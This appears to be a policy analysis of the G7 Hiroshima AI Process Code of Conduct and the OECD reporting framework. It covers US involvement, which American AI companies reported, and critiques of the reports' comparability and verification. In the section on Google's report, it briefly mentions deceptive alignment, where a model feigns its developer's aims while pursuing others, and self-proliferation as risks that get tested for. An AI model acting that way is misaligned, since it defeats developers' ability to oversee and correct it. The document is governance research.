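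The Code has apparently never changed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) reproduces the Japanese communications ministry's list of official documents, and the only version of the Code on it is the original from October 2023. That December, the ministers again called the Code "a living document" and intended to keep it under review. But the annex to the Trento declaration and the Kananaskis, Montréal and Paris texts do not report a review or an update.

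The governments promised to update the Code only "as necessary", so they have not clearly broken their word. But if AI agents had become important enough by 2026 for the OECD to revise its questionnaire, it is hard to see why the Code, which has no action on agents, needed no changes.

### Who did the work?

One can reasonably argue that the system's existence alone means the United States kept its promise. The G7 governments promised to develop proposals and ended up with a working questionnaire, which is more than the October 2023 text required. They made the promise together and gave no member a separate task. G7 statements also need every member's agreement, so the United States could have held the project up at several points and did not. Trump had shown he was willing to disown a G7 text when he withdrew his endorsement of the 2018 summit communiqué.

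The US government agreed to the reporting system, but other governments did the work that can be traced to a particular government. Italy's presidency organised the drafting and the pilot, and France helped to host the launch. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs the website promised in December 2023, where its page *Reporting Framework* directs visitors to the reports on the OECD's site. Japan also led the effort to win over other countries. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to CAIDP, and it hosted both of the group's in-person meetings. When the OECD held an event on the reporting framework in New Delhi in February 2026, the co-hosts were the Japanese ministry, the Indian company Infosys and the American company Microsoft, but not the US government.

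This may be unfair to American officials, who probably commented on drafts in the working group. The group's discussions were private, and a government can influence a text substantially without leaving any public sign. But that uncertainty applies to both Biden's and Trump's officials, and it is no reason to assume that the United States was a leading contributor.

Scores for how well governments keep their G7 promises are of little help in judging what each did to set up reporting. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, puts American compliance with 22 digital and AI commitments at 76%, the same as France and Germany. Japan scored 71% and Italy 51%, even though they did much of the work on reporting, so the scores clearly reflect other things.

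The United States agreed to support the reporting framework in Montréal in 2025 and again, in stronger terms, in Paris in 2026, but it seems to have stopped promoting the Code itself. Biden's State Department was trying to win the Code more supporters abroad in 2024, and there is no public evidence that Trump's has done the same. The other governments also gave the Code less attention over this period, so the change cannot be attributed to the United States alone.

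On balance, even before Trump returned to office, the United States kept the monitoring promise as one member of a group and relied on the other members and the OECD to carry it out.

### The American presidency in 2027

The United States will be harder to overlook in 2027, when it holds the G7 presidency. The G7 ministers welcomed the upcoming US presidency of the group in the last line of their Paris declaration, but the US government does not appear to have announced its AI plans for that year. It did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

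The country that holds the G7 presidency largely sets the agenda. Italy used its year to build the reporting framework, while Canada focused mostly on helping businesses adopt AI. If the United States ignores the framework, companies can probably go on reporting as before, since the OECD runs the system and accepts reports all year round. Updating the Code would require a new agreement among the G7 governments, and the US government, which complained of vague "codes of conduct", will chair their meetings in 2027.

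## Which American companies reported, and what their reports show

Most of the leading American AI developers have told the OECD how they apply the Code, but Meta and xAI have not. The OECD does not check the reports, so they show only what companies say they do.

### How reporting works

The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matches each section to actions in the Code, and together the sections cover all 11:

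1. Identifying and evaluating risks (actions 1, 4, 6 and 10)
2. Managing risks and securing information (actions 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 11)
3. Publishing information about advanced systems (actions 3, 4, 5, 10 and 11)
4. Governance and handling of incidents (actions 2, 4, 5, 10 and 11)
5. Labelling AI-generated content (actions 7 and 10)
6. Research on safety and risks to society (actions 1, 7 and 8)
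7. Benefits to society, such as education (action 9)

Companies answered all but one of the questions in their own words, with no limit on length. The exception was a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) gives a completion time of three to four hours. Version 2.0 of the framework has the same seven themes, but many of its questions combine written answers with tick-boxes.

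The OECD publishes every report in full under the company's name. Its rules for the first version called for a new report at least every 12 months. Under those rules, staff would check that the organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but they would "not assess or verify the substance". In a notice that now accompanies the list of reports, the OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" anything before publication.

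Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand". This is the nearest thing to signing the Code, but the OECD states that a listing is not an endorsement of a company's practices or a certification that it complies with the Code. Under the first version's rules, the OECD could remove a company that acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff do not look for such inconsistencies, so the OECD would probably have to learn of them from someone else.

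### The American reporters

As of 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Seven from each year are American. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, counted the pages of the 2025 reports.

| Organisation | 2025 report | Pages in 2025 | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 April | 60 | 2 October |
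| Salesforce | 15 April | 34 | 2 October |
| OpenAI | 15 April | 30 | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 28 | 2 October (probably) |
| Amazon | 31 October | 23 | None by 30 November |
| West Lake Research & Education Service | 17 March | 13 | None by 30 November |
| Anthropic | 15 April | 10 | 2 October |
| Felaris Global | None | – | 2 October |
| SUHUL LLC | None | – | 10 November |

The text of the list omits the name of one American organisation for both 2025 and 2026. The unnamed 2025 entry has the same date as Google's first report, so the unnamed 2026 entry is most likely Google's second.

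Amazon pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version, according to the OECD's list of pledges, but had not done so 13 months after its first report. The OECD's next analysis will now cover reports submitted up to 15 January 2027, so Amazon still has time to be included. Anthropic reported in 2026 but was not on the list of pledges. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number of pledges at 57, and fewer than half of those organisations had reported by the end of November.

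Seven American companies reported in 2025: six large ones and West Lake, which has fewer than 10 employees. By the end of November 2026, the total for that year was also seven, consisting of five of the same large companies and two newcomers. The worldwide total grew by 10 from 2025 to 2026. Ten French organisations reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, and none had reported the year before.

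### The companies that never reported

Apple joined the White House commitments in 2024, bringing the number of American signatories to 14. Six of them have reported to the OECD at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other eight have never reported: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI. The two foreign signatories are Canada's Cohere, which reported in 2026, and Britain's Stability AI, which has never reported. Elon Musk's xAI has neither signed the commitments nor reported.

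Meta's and xAI's absences matter more than Palantir's, because both companies have built large general-purpose models, which are what the Code is about. Palantir mainly sells software that can run on other companies' models, so fewer of the Code's actions apply to it. Inflection's absence is the most surprising because it publicly welcomed the Code on the day it came out, although most of its staff had moved to Microsoft by the time reporting opened.

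Meta has never answered the questionnaire, though it must have known about it, because it sat on the task force that advised the OECD on the questions. Databricks, another American company that has never answered, was also on the task force. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's members had reported by late 2025.

The OECD's list does not include reasons for a company's absence. Bogen and colleagues suggest several things that could discourage companies from reporting, including the staff time needed to decide what to write and uncertainty about who the readers are. They add that a company with good practices gains little if outsiders cannot tell its report from a weaker one, and that a company with poor practices may not want to make comparison easy. Any of these could apply to Meta or Apple, but there is no direct evidence that they do. None of the eight companies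 broke the White House commitments by not reporting to the OECD, because the commitments did not include doing so.

### What Google wrote about risk

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a useful example because Google answered the questions on risk at some length instead of relying mainly on links.

Google's most specific answers are about how it decides when a model has become dangerous. Its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company responds. One set of levels concerns misuse by people, and another concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that may reach one of these levels before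 the next round of tests. In these answers, Google explains the procedure clearly but does not define any of the levels, give the alert threshold or say how often it runs the tests.

Google also gave details about who tests its models but not about the results. External groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of the Gemini 1.5 model. Some groups worked on the tests full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google's answer did not name the groups.

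Other answers are general enough to fit almost any large developer. Google wrote that it takes "a scientific approach to mapping AI risks" and that test results help to "inform launch decisions". Readers cannot tell from this who makes those decisions or whether a bad result has ever delayed a product. When the OECD asked what caveats apply to Google's risk measurements, the company listed things it measures, partly repeating earlier answers, and gave no caveats.

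The answers are also hard to check against the Code. Google said it tests its models for risks such as self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, harm to children and persuasion. It did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons anywhere in this section, although they come first in the Code's list of risks. Google may have run those tests, since it gave the four risks only as examples, but readers cannot tell from this section whether it followed one of the most concrete parts of action 1.

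Other American developers answered the same questions very differently. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) starts from its Preparedness Framework, under which a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs additional safeguards. In the risk section of Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), seven of the eight answers only direct the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a collection of web pages about its policies, and the eighth is "yes".

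The pages Anthropic links to may well be more informative than Google's answers, and a 10-page report doesn't mean that Anthropic does less safety work than Microsoft, which wrote 60 pages. But Anthropic can change its web pages at any time, so a reader who wants to know how its practices changed between 2025 and 2026 would need old copies of those pages as well as the two reports.

### What changed in the 2026 questions

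The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* would fill some of the gaps in Google's answers. Companies now tick a box if they have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must then explain in writing how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable".

The OECD also asks who has the authority to approve a release, what evidence that person needs and who else has to sign off. In 2025 it asked only how companies test whether a system is ready to leave development. It now asks how companies use incident reports, instead of asking a yes-or-no question about them. New boxes cover independent red-teaming, the involvement of government AI safety institutes, and the risks from AI agents, including what happens when several agents interact.

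These are better questions, but companies can still answer the whole risk section without publishing any test results. Some boxes in other sections also require little. In the copyright section, for example, companies can tick one for consulting an intellectual property lawyer and another for not unlawfully bypassing technical protections on data.

### What the analysts found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, was the first systematic analysis of the reports and covered 20 organisations. The OECD has since described it as an analysis of all 25 reports from 2025, but five of those, including Amazon's, came out after September.

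The OECD (2025) highlighted that companies' methods, such as adversarial testing and using AI tools to understand how models behave, were growing more sophisticated. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in their contracts with clients. That difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is the companies' own descriptions, and a large company with a policy department is likely to describe its methods better even if the methods are no better.

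Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. He also noticed an emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how organisations govern AI. That makes it harder to credit the Code with any good practice in the reports, since some companies may have been describing work they were doing anyway to comply with European law.

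Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and others. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative of the AI community. Respondents were probably more interested in AI reporting than most people, yet about half had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail.

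The study found two main weaknesses in the reports. First, they are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. About a third relied heavily on links. Second, readers can rarely verify the reports' claims. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned or experimental ones. They described red-teaming but seldom gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked.

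Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions for this. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how it does X. They also observed that companies under intense public scrutiny may choose to provide less detail, even when they have ample capacity to provide more. Anthropic's seven links and Google's missing results are both consistent with this.

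The study has some ties to the companies it assessed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. Its praise for the framework therefore calls for some caution, though anyone can check its criticisms against the public reports.

The OECD has begun to analyse the reports that 31 organisations, six of them American, submitted between June and September 2026. Its first post, *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026), introduces the reports. According to the second, *Governing agentic AI* (1 December), 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system in which an agent works, including the tools and data it can reach, as well as the model itself.

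Such figures would have been hard to produce from the 2025 reports, because the OECD had not asked directly about agents. But they weight OpenAI the same as a consultancy with a handful of staff, and a missing practice matters far more at a company that supplies agents to millions of people.

### Are the reports worth having?

Supporters of the loose format argue that it lets very different organisations take part. Bogen and colleagues accept this, and warn that identical requirements could be irrelevant or misleading for some. They also found that filling in the questionnaire can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and spot gaps in its policies, even if nobody outside the company reads the result.

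Participants have resisted attempts to judge the reports more strictly. Bogen and colleagues recount that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 reporting organisations, including four American firms, and met objections to their proposal to rank or score reports. According to the OECD post *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, several participants thought that publishing even a modest report "should be celebrated rather than penalised". That is reasonable for a small business explaining itself for the first time, but less persuasive for the largest AI developers, which already have safety staff and publish a great deal about their models.

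The argument that flexibility encourages participation is also weaker for the United States than for the framework as a whole. Flexibility may have helped attract small organisations, but after two rounds no major American developer had joined the six that reported in 2025, and Amazon had not yet reported again.

The critics have largely got the changes they wanted on comparability. Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing structured and open questions and giving guidance on which ones apply to which kind of company, and version 2.0 does both. The OECD says readers can now see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out.

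Verification has not improved in the same way, because the OECD still publishes whatever companies submit. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. They also suggested that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. That would give American companies a commercial reason to report, but it would also make unchecked reports riskier.
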